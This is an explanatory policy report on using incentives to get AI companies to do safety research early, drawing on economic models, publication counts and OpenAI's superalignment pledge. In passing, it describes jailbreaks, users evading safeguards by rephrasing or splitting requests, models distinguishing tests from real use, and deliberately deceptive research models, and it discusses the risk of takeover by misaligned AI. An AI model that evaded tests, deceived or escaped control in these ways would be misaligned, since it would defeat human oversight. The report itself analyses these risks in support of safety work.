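# How governments can prepare for advanced AI by rewarding safety research in advance

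## What does it mean to prepare for AI that does not exist yet?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many different jobs, from writing computer code to answering questions about chemistry. Successive generations have become more capable, and some of their new abilities can also be used for harm. A system that writes working code, for example, can help a criminal write malware. Safeguards against such uses can take years to invent, and the system that needs them may go on sale first. For governments, preparing for AI that does not exist yet means getting work on safeguards started early, based on a forecast, and giving the companies that build the systems a reason to do it.

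### Capability research and safety research

Capability research tries to expand AI systems' capabilities, which are the things they can do, such as finding a flaw in software. One recent example of this research is inference-time scaling, in which a model uses extra computing power to write out intermediate steps before giving its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, credits the technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

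Safety research tries to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. In red-teaming, for example, evaluators act as attackers. They might look for "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request that get a model past its restrictions, so that the developer can fix the weakness before someone malicious finds it. Part of this work is routine quality control, but how to get trustworthy results from it is still a research problem. In the same 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues point out that the results vary with the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model has, and that a team which finds nothing has not shown the risk to be low.

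In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes capability research from safety research by their effects. Capability research advances the frontier, while safety research builds knowledge that reduces danger later. But a single project can do both. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and a better product. Estimates of how much safety research is being done differ partly because of this overlap.

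Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the five largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which many sources still call xAI. A new dangerous capability will probably appear first in one of their models, and much of the research on containing it requires access to those models. The developers also have commercial reasons to do less of that research than the public would want.

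### The chain from foresight to safeguard

To prepare in this way, a government foresees an AI capability and sets an incentive, meaning a rule, payment or penalty that changes what a company gains or loses by doing safety research. Companies respond by doing the research and, if all goes well, produce a usable safeguard before the capability exists.

Let *w* be the warning time between the forecast and the arrival of the capability. Let *d* be the time the government needs to put its incentive in place, *r* the time companies need to hire people and set aside computing power, and *s* the time the research takes, including the work of turning a result into something that runs in a product. The safeguard is on time only if *d* + *r* + *s* is no larger than *w*, so a delay in legislation matters as much as an equal delay in research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has four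 years of warning. It spends eighteen months on legislation, companies take six months to respond, and the research takes two and a half years. The safeguard arrives half a year late, even though nobody was idle.

Delay has different consequences at each step, though. A late forecast shortens *w* for everyone who acts on it. If the incentive is late, companies start the research only when the danger is already visible in their own products. If the research itself is late, a company has to choose between releasing a system without the safeguard and falling behind rivals that release theirs without it. A forecast can also be wrong about the kind of danger, and the research may then produce a defence against something that never happens. *w* can also be negative. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, observed that developers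 often discover what a model can do only after they have released it.

Lost time can be made up by doing the research faster or by delaying the capability. Gan's paper models both. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. If a regulator moves computing power from customers to safety research, safety knowledge accumulates faster and the capabilities arrive when they would have anyway. If the regulator takes it from capability research instead, safety research gets the same direct boost, and each capability also arrives later, which gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate. The drawback is that the world spends longer at each level of danger along the way and waits longer for better services.

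In Gan's model, customer-funded safety work concentrated early in the period cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed under full-speed development. At the model's baseline budget, the resulting risk is within one percentage point of that under the best rule he tested that also slows capability research. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results are not forecasts. They do suggest that starting safety work early can achieve much of the risk reduction that people usually expect from a slowdown, provided that safety research responds to computing power roughly as the model assumes.

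A safeguard can still be worth having if it arrives after the AI capability it guards against, though having it ready beforehand is more cautious. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: a company develops a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a harmful way, an initial harm follows, and wider damage follows from that. Its example is spear phishing, where a criminal sends a message tailored to trick a particular person into giving up access to a computer system. The developer can train its model to refuse to write such messages, or restrict who may use the model. If both measures fail or come too late, likely victims can still train their staff and limit how many people can open sensitive files. After a break-in, they can reduce what the criminal gains from it.

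The later stages matter more as the technology gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A safeguard that depends on a handful of frontier developers therefore protects the public only while no one else has the capability. Other defences have to be ready by the time others acquire it.

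### The case as scientists put it in 2024

The *Science* article was an early, full statement of the argument for preparing. It was published on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for their second summit on AI safety. According to *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a University of Oxford press release, the article's 25 authors came from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere. They included Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to found modern AI, and the economist and psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before it was published.

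The proposal to reward safety research in advance was a response to how little of that research existed as AI advanced. Companies were racing to build systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, and such systems might arrive within the current decade or the next. Meanwhile, the proposal cited estimates that only 1 to 3% of publications on AI were about safety. Those estimates came from two research groups at Georgetown University. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reports a figure of 2% from one of the same groups, so it does not independently confirm them.

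Developers can often make AI more capable by training a bigger model with more computing power. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety problems cannot be solved this way and are unlikely to resolve themselves as systems improve. They listed some that need breakthroughs, such as understanding a model's inner workings, supervising a system that can produce false but convincing output, and getting predictable behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Others concern the tools that governments would use: tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a system is inclined to use them, and defences for society if all other safeguards fail. The researchers did not know whether technical work could solve these problems in time, but argued that more effort was likely to help because so few people had tried.

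So they asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to spending on capabilities. The article gives no calculation for the fraction, which is best read as a statement about priorities. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and co-author, called one-third a minimum in the University of Oxford release. The article mentioned that governments could use prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if someone makes it) alongside ordinary research grants.

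The article's most important claim, made in a single sentence, is that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. It bases this on the scale of the possible harm, which it says could extend to an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. It adds that society took decades to confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI. It does not quantify the harm from being unprepared or from preparing too early. Someone who thinks the worst outcomes are very unlikely, or that premature rules do lasting damage, can reject this claim and still accept the rest of the article.

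### How much safety research there is now

More recent counts show growth. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The paper defined safety more narrowly than this report's opening pages do, because it put work on the reliability of ordinary, less capable systems in a separate category. The count also leaves out research that companies never submit to a conference.

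Figures from inside the companies are scarcer. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic introduced the allocation of computing power as something the public should be able to follow. Soni reported for Reuters in September 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out. These are the company's own figures, and it counted work as capability research if it served safety and capability equally. Anthropic also cautioned, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power.

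A headcount gives a lower figure of roughly 3%. For Mint's opinion column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and websites and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. All the companies except xAI said the estimate was too low but declined to provide another.

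The available figures measure different things (papers, computing power and staff), and none measures budgets, so nobody can say precisely how far the industry is from the one-third mark. All of them are well below it, though the 2024 figure of 1 to 3% no longer describes the main conferences.

Silva counted these papers to argue that the field's attention to future catastrophe comes at the expense of people whom AI systems already harm, above all Black people. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. The *Science* paper had rejected the choice between present and future risks, arguing that they often share mechanisms and solutions. That may well be true, but Silva's figures suggest that researchers have mostly not worked on the two together.

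### Acting before the evidence is in

A government that accepts the case for preparing must still decide how much to do before the evidence is conclusive. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. Evidence is slow to accumulate because tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in use, models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and developers have reasons to keep what they know private.

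Yoshua Bengio was the first author of the *Science* article and also chairs the international report. The article argues for a position, while the report makes no policy recommendations. The report is meant to ease the dilemma by setting out what researchers know and what they don't.

Companies can respond to an unproven risk if they already have safeguards to add. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They had no proof of danger, but they had additional safeguards available, so they released the models with them. Those safeguards are imperfect, since users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Without them, though, the companies would have had to choose between holding the models back and taking the risk.

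David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older form of this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, society can change it easily, but nobody yet knows what needs to change. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's version is harsher because society loses control as well as time by waiting. Open-weight models are the clearest case in AI. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run it, and, as Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report, nobody can recall the model once it is released.

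Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily correct when they turned out to be wrong, rather than better forecasts. A government can stop funding a research programme, and much of what the researchers learned will keep its value if the capability comes five years later than expected. A licensing system designed around a capability that then takes another form is much harder to undo. The claim that preparing too early does little harm is therefore easier to believe about research than about binding rules. Gan similarly finds in his model that little is lost by committing to a fixed share of safety research before anyone knows which safety technology will work. He makes an exception for safety work that also advances capability. Such work can bring the dangerous capability forward and use up some of the warning time that it was meant to fill.

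## Why do companies do less safety research than the public would want?

Companies pay for safety research when it protects their own revenue. A chatbot that invents refund policies is hard to sell, so its developer has good reason to fix it without government help. Economists call it a market failure when incentives like these leave people with less of something than they would find worth paying for. The market-failure argument therefore applies to particular kinds of safety research, and it depends on showing why commercial incentives are enough to fund some kinds but not others.

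### What customers will pay for

The best argument for leaving companies alone is that an unreliable model is a poor product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They keep businesses from using AI where mistakes are expensive, as in much of finance, so a company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Trout works for an AI insurance company and wants to require developers to insure against catastrophes, but he sees little need to intervene over everyday accidents because competition already makes companies work on preventing them.

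Some commercially valuable techniques began as safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that researchers first developed the technique for safety and that it made models much more helpful. A company that refines it to win customers also makes its models less likely to give advice on committing crimes. If methods for preventing ordinary errors work on worse ones too, the public gets part of its protection against catastrophe without having to fund it.

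Carmakers have had mixed success competing on safety. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recalls that Volvo bet on safety while its competitors focused on horsepower and design, and that it became one of the most recognised car brands in the world. Ford's safety campaign, led by its executive Robert McNamara, was less successful. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars" while cutting the campaign back.

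Volvo's customers, though, were buying protection for themselves and their families. They would have paid less for a feature that protected only strangers, and probably nothing for one whose benefit they couldn't judge. A bank can check whether a model gets its figures right, but not easily whether the same model would help someone design a pathogen. If it did, the bank would be no worse off than anybody else.

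### Who pays when a chatbot goes wrong

Even everyday safety can fall short, because the company best placed to improve an AI model is often not the one that suffers when it fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically, with one AI provider and several competing client firms. In its example, the clients are travel agencies that use the provider's model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency takes the blame.

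The provider first decides how much safety data to collect, meaning examples for training the model to avoid such mistakes. Each client then bargains with the provider over the fee for access. After that, each client decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the clients compete for customers. Tsoy works backwards from the last stage, because each company makes its choice with the later stages in mind.

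More data reduces the cost of accidents, but each addition helps less than the last. The client has an amount *k* of its own data, and the provider has an amount *n*, which equals 1 before the provider adds any. The client's data suits its business better, so Tsoy counts it in full and discounts the provider's by raising *n* to a power below one. If that power is one-half, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the client's. The client's cost per sale is then *a* + *b*/√(*k* + √*n*), where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the extra cost of accidents before any additional training. Tsoy doesn't fix either power in this formula; one-half keeps the arithmetic simple. Quadrupling the total useful data, *k* + √*n*, halves the cost of accidents.

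A client adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves. The provider's data counts towards that amount, so the more the provider supplies, the less the client spends on its own data, though the client never cuts back so much that the total amount of data falls.

Each client aims for more safety data than the clients would choose as a group. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it expands and takes bookings from the others. Those bookings are a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. In Tsoy's formulas, if five clients offer moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its costs as the industry does. It therefore aims for about three-quarters more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. That may still be too little for everyone else. When customers' gains from cheaper and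 more plentiful services are included, the same five clients aim slightly too low. Adding more clients lowers the target further, because competition leaves each with less business over which to spread the cost of data.

The provider, by contrast, pays for its safety data before bargaining starts. That money is spent whether or not a particular client signs, so the client can bargain as if the data had cost nothing. The fee gives the provider only a share of the client's gain from a safer model. If the two have equal bargaining power and the client pays a flat subscription, the provider bears the whole cost of its data and receives half the benefit. With the exponents of one-half used above, and as long as clients are adding data too, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit.

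In that case the finished products are no less safe, because the clients make up the shortfall. But this is wasteful, since five agencies each teach the model something the provider could have taught it once. When clients add no data of their own, a shortfall in the provider's data makes the product less safe. However, such a provider can also invest more than is best for the industry, because its fees include a share of what clients gain at one another's expense. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider *may* invest too little.

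A government could require the provider to collect a minimum amount of safety data. Clients would then collect less, but the total would not fall. A moderate standard would also raise the industry's profit, because it would make the provider do what its clients would jointly have paid for. A minimum standard for the finished product would make clients do more only if they don't already meet it. If either standard is too strict, clients may give up the model or the provider may leave the market.

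Subsidies can raise both safety and profits, at public expense. They increase total safety if they go to the clients when the clients are adding their own data, and to the provider when they are not. Shifting existing accident costs from the clients to the provider has no effect, because the provider raises its fees to cover them. These results assume that the regulator can enforce its rules perfectly.

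Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors, leaving out catastrophic risks. The model also treats investment as collecting more data for methods that already work, whereas much research on future systems has to find a method first. And *b* covers only accidents that harm the companies themselves.

### Harms that fall on outsiders

Suppose the travel agencies in the same example bore only a quarter of the harm their chatbots did. They would then aim for about 40% of the safety data they would want if they bore all the harm. The harm they don't bear is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction.

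If someone uses a model to cause a catastrophe, such as an epidemic, nearly all the harm will fall on people who aren't the developer's customers, and no court can make a company pay more than it owns. Companies already have a reason to fix errors that annoy paying users, but they have less reason to do research on rare and very large harms, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and ways of keeping control of a system that works against its developer.

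Trout sees a sign of this in a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% of whom wanted the field to give safety research "more" or "much more" priority. When the examples in the question included biased AI decisions, about the same share wanted higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". He concludes that researchers consider catastrophic risks especially neglected. A change of wording is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the survey measures opinion rather than spending.

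An accident at one AI company could also harm its rivals. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, hurt the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects a comparable AI accident to do the same to the AI industry. A careful company's spending on safety would then protect a reputation that it shares with careless companies.

### Research that rivals can copy

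Research can also have spillovers, which are benefits that go to someone other than the firm that paid for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new way of detecting deception in AI models costs $30 million to develop and is worth $20 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $100 million from it, but none of them would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to publish. Tsoy's provider recovers part of the benefit through its fees, but a developer can't charge its rivals for the benefit they receive.

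A company's safety research easily spreads to its competitors. Its results are mostly ideas and software, and Trout cites economists' finding that such intangible assets spill over more than other assets do. The people who know how to use the results can also leave for a competitor, because non-compete clauses are void in California, where much of the industry's workforce is.

A company has more reason to do research if it can keep the results secret, but everyone else then has to repeat the work or go without. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to keep a finding secret when it would also make models more capable, or when publishing a defence would help attackers get round it. Spillovers therefore do little to discourage work on defences that a developer fits to its own product. They most discourage work on general methods that anyone can use after reading the paper.

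Fixed costs also discourage companies from doing safety research. A developer has to pay for a research programme before knowing whether it will work, and the cost is the same however many customers use the result. Large developers can spread that cost over many customers, just as the return on safety data for Tsoy's provider rises with its number of clients, but small developers may not be able to. Refinements of existing methods mostly avoid this problem because a company can fund them a little at a time and stop when they are no longer profitable.

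Trout contrasts such refinements with exploratory work on systems that are safe by design or come with mathematical guarantees, which would require scientific breakthroughs. He strongly suspects that spillovers and fixed costs hold this work back. His suspicion follows from ordinary economics, but he gives no estimate of the shortfall.

### Racing for the market

A company might accept all these costs and still hesitate to take the time for safety research. Trout points out that for a start-up that depends on investors' money, falling behind competitors is a more pressing danger than a rare catastrophe.

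*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's own chance of winning, while safety lowers the probability of a disaster that would hit every firm. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this could explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while spending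 billions on the technology, since a rule that binds everyone lets them slow down without losing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this pressure with illustrative numbers for three companies. In the model, a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the business of all three, but each counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds. They get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months if they set a common pace in their joint interest.

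Gan attributes most of the difference to the contest for commercial leadership. Removing the contest before correcting for the shared danger closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk when the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% when it is 25%. These shares depend on which is done first, and averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% and 44% of the gap, respectively. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at a speed he had assumed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but can't establish that it is that strong.

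Gan again assumes that the three companies in this model start with 5% of their computing power in safety research and 50% in capability research. If a rule raised the safety share to 25% for all three, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. A common pace would lower it to 4%. Safety work was nearly as effective as a slowdown in Gan's earlier paper, but that paper compared measures within a fixed budget. In this model, a common pace lets the companies take as long as suits them jointly, which gives safety researchers more than four extra years.

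Races therefore do the most harm to research that takes years and that more spending can't speed up. Research that can go into the next release is much less at risk. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour reinforcement learning from human feedback over debate, a method in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person judges between them, because the benefits of debate would come later and be less certain. Races can also weaken testing before release. Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing the model.

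### What the companies chose to publish

If these explanations are right, companies should publish most on topics that also help them commercially. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into 11 topics, two of which turned out to have none. For each topic they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. These are seven of the topics:

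| Topic | Papers | Commercial reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful and prevents embarrassing answers |
| Understanding a model's inner workings | 19 | Attracts skilled staff; may help with rules that require explanations |
| Reliability on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up uses where errors are costly |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Help satisfy regulators, but a failed test is bad publicity |
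| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Little benefit to current products |
| Small models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | May alarm the public and invite regulation |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Blame is hard to assign, though cooperation between systems has value |

Delaney and colleagues expected the last three to stay neglected unless governments, philanthropists or universities paid for them. They argued that building the small misbehaving models can be commercially risky for a company as well as unprofitable. Researchers build such models to find out, for example, whether safety training removes a tendency to deceive. A company that does this work well gives regulators better evidence for new rules, and if its product later causes harm, a court may be more likely to find it negligent because it knew of the danger.

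The pattern fits the market-failure argument, though not perfectly. Research on the inner workings of models came second even though its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's particular values and history may explain this better than its incentives do. If so, founders' convictions can lead a company to do some safety research that the market would leave undone.

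Counting papers also misses research that companies don't publish. The count of zero for interacting systems overstates the neglect, because the search missed some relevant Google DeepMind papers whose titles lacked the right keywords or whose first authors worked elsewhere. The count of nine papers on tests for dangerous properties may make the companies' work look better than it is. A developer that writes its own test has a reason to make it easy to pass, and the count doesn't measure how hard the tests were.

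These shares are for the period up to July 2024 and may have changed a lot since. Silva's newer count runs to 2025, but it covers conference papers in general, so it doesn't show how the companies' shares have changed.

### How lopsided is the spending?

The shortage would be easier to judge if companies published what they spend. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel in the *SMU Law Review*, claims that AI laboratories spend "tens to hundreds of times more" on capability than on safety. The claim supports their case for a tax credit for safety research. They called investment in safety "anemic" in the abstract of a 2025 draft, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), but gave no ratio there.

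If the ratio of capability research to safety research is 10 to 1, safety gets about 9% of the combined total, and at 100 to 1 it gets about 1%. Anthropic reported that safety took 6% of its research computing power in a sample week, which is roughly 16 to 1 if everything else counts as capability research. Its figure for research that AI carried out was 12%, or about 7 to 1. Glass.ai's headcount at four companies gives nearly 30 to 1, but many of the other employees there work in sales, administration or legal roles.

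"Tens" is therefore plausible. None of these figures supports "hundreds", which would require a safety share of half a percent or less. A company with a very small safety team might have a share that low, and so might one with an ordinary team if the count included the full cost of training its largest models.

The ratio of capability spending to safety spending depends heavily on whether work with human feedback counts as safety research. That work made up 39% of the papers in the 2024 review. If spending followed the same pattern, counting it as capability research instead would change a ratio of 30 to 1 into one of about 50 to 1.

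Companies would have to publish what they spend on staff and computing power, including the training of the models they release, and separately report work that serves both purposes, to settle the matter. The totals available so far aren't detailed enough. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, but that sum combines training, research computing, salaries and data.

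Even an accurate ratio would not show whether companies spend too little on safety research, because training a frontier model is expensive whatever its developer thinks about safety. The market-failure argument depends on whether the next dollar would do the public more good in safety research than where the company now spends it. Answering that requires evidence about what the research achieves as well as what it costs.

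### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. According to Trout, it had been the company's only team dedicated to the safety and control of future superhuman systems.

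Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received close to the promised 20%.

Outsiders could not check at the time whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because it had not published how much computing power it had secured, how it would spread the 20% over four years or which work would count. OpenAI could also have kept its promise while giving safety a tiny share of its resources, because the 20% applied only to the computing power it had in 2023. If its computing power doubled every year, that amount would be 1.25% of the total by 2027.

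A pledge that others can check may be worth more than the research it funds. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when a company credibly commits to more safety and less speed. Gan finds a weaker effect, with rivals slowing only part of the way. In both models, rivals respond to what the company actually does, but OpenAI's rivals could not see how much computing power the team received.

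## What would a government need to know about future systems to set the right incentive?

Before a government can write a law or budget that encourages safety research, it has to decide when the incentive starts, how large it is, which companies it covers, and whether it rewards their effort or their results. Each choice depends on facts about future AI systems that nobody knows yet. Economic models can show which of these facts matter most, but they can't supply them.

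### Six unknowns and the choices they settle

| What the government doesn't know | What the answer would settle |
|---|---|
| When a dangerous capability will arrive | When the incentive has to start |
| How likely the harm is, and how large | How much to spend, or how heavy a penalty to set |
| How productive safety research is, and how long it takes | How much to spend and when to start |
| Whether AI will do much of the research | Whether to pay for people now or for computing power later |
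| How many developers will be at the frontier | Whom to pay or bind |
| Whether anyone can measure progress in safety | Whether to pay for effort or for results |

The arrival date of future systems matters because every measure has a lead time, the delay between deciding on it and its first useful effect. A two-year forecasting error can determine whether legislation, hiring and research finish in time.

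The number of developers affects the form of the incentive as well as its cost. A government can negotiate with five companies and inspect the work of each, but it would need a general rule for five hundred. The number also tends to grow. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how more actors find a capability worth acquiring as it gets cheaper to reproduce. Paying today's leading developers may therefore get them to invent a safeguard, but the government may need something else to make later developers use it.

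### What a smaller risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, paying that sum in instalments would take about 5% of GDP a year.

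The $100,000 is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. How much to spend depends on how far the next dollar reduces it. Let *x* be spending per person, *δ*(*x*) the probability of death that remains after that spending, and *v* the value of a life. One more dollar lowers the probability by −*δ*′(*x*), the slope of *δ* with its sign reversed. In simplified form, Jones's reasoning is that spending should rise until

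−*δ*′(*x*) × *v* = 1,

which is the point where the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of safety. The value *v* is itself a ratio. It divides the well-being that people expect from the rest of their lives by the well-being they would get from one more dollar today, so it rises as they grow richer and a dollar matters less to them.

If spending has no effect on the risk, *δ*′(*x*) is zero and the left-hand side never reaches 1, so the right amount to spend is nothing, however great the danger.

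The right budget depends on how much safety research reduces risk. Suppose the risk is 1% and spending a certain amount per person halves it, with each further payment of the same size halving the remaining risk. If that amount is $1,000, the best total to spend is about $6,100 per person. At $10,000, the best total rises to about $28,000, but at $50,000 it falls to about $24,000, and above roughly $69,000 no spending is worthwhile. So a government should spend the most when safety research is moderately productive. It should spend little when the research is very productive, because a little is enough, and nothing when it is very unproductive.

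The best amount to spend rises much more slowly than the risk. If each halving of the risk costs $10,000 a person, the best total spending is $28,000 a person when the risk is 1% and about $61,000 when it is 10%. Spending only about doubles because a little over three extra halvings offset a tenfold increase in risk. However, that increase would make research worth funding at ten times the price.

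Jones's own model covers many more combinations of assumptions, and in most of them it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, which for the United States is more than $300 billion, even if nobody places any value on future generations. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, a post on the investment blog klementoninvesting, reports much higher figures from Jones's paper. In the starting case, the figure is about four times what the US government spends on defence. If the assumed risk over the next ten years is halved, it is 8.3% of GDP a year. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk rather than half, it is 5.9%, and if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren, it is 29.5%. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

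To check whether such sums are plausible, Jones points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows that a country will accept large losses to avoid a danger of that size. But it is little help in estimating *δ*′(*x*), because people understood fairly well how staying at home reduced infections, and nobody has comparable evidence for safety research.

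One way around the problem is break-even analysis, which finds the smallest effect that would justify the cost. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026) describes a study that applies this method to a major national programme of research on trustworthy AI, under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. As a rough example, suppose a programme costs $100 billion in a country of 340 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme has to save 10,000 lives on average to pay for itself, which means lowering each person's risk of death by about 0.003 percentage points. If that risk is 1%, the programme has to remove only 1/340 of it.

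That is a low threshold. The programme would fail to meet it only if the research were nearly useless or the danger tiny. But almost any programme to prevent a catastrophe would meet it too, so the calculation can't help a government choose between such programmes. It also doesn't measure how much of the work companies would have done anyway.

The case for spending doesn't have to rest on the risk of extinction either. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that in a world where AI accidents are normal, even a modest advantage in coping with them could give a country a decisive competitive edge over time.

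### How productive safety research is

Jones treats the problem as one of money, while Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats it as one of time. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on danger and a deadline for new capabilities. The ceiling would keep the chance of catastrophe in any month from exceeding a set level. The deadline would ensure that no capability arrives more than a set number of months late and that no rival can take the lead in the meantime.

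Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The period he models starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan also cites lower estimates from a forecasting team, which puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and from surveys of AI researchers, with medians of 5 to 10%. He sets the ceiling at a little under 5% a month for three frontier companies together, and the deadline at twelve months.

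In the model, the danger per month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*^(−*S*).

*F* is the capability of the best model. *h*(*F*) is the danger of using that model for a month, and *k*(*F*) is the danger that comes with each further unit of capability. Speed is how fast capability grows. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the danger, whichever model is in use.

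Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve that danger about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months if a laboratory did nothing but safety research, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would be too short, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

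A regulator with these two promises to keep should worry more about its estimate of safety research's productivity than about its estimate of the final model's danger. By the same arithmetic, if the model turned out to be twice as dangerous as expected, the laboratory would need another 2.9 months to halve the danger once more. If safety research turned out to be half as productive as expected, the minimum would double to more than 34 months, and the laboratory would miss the deadline.

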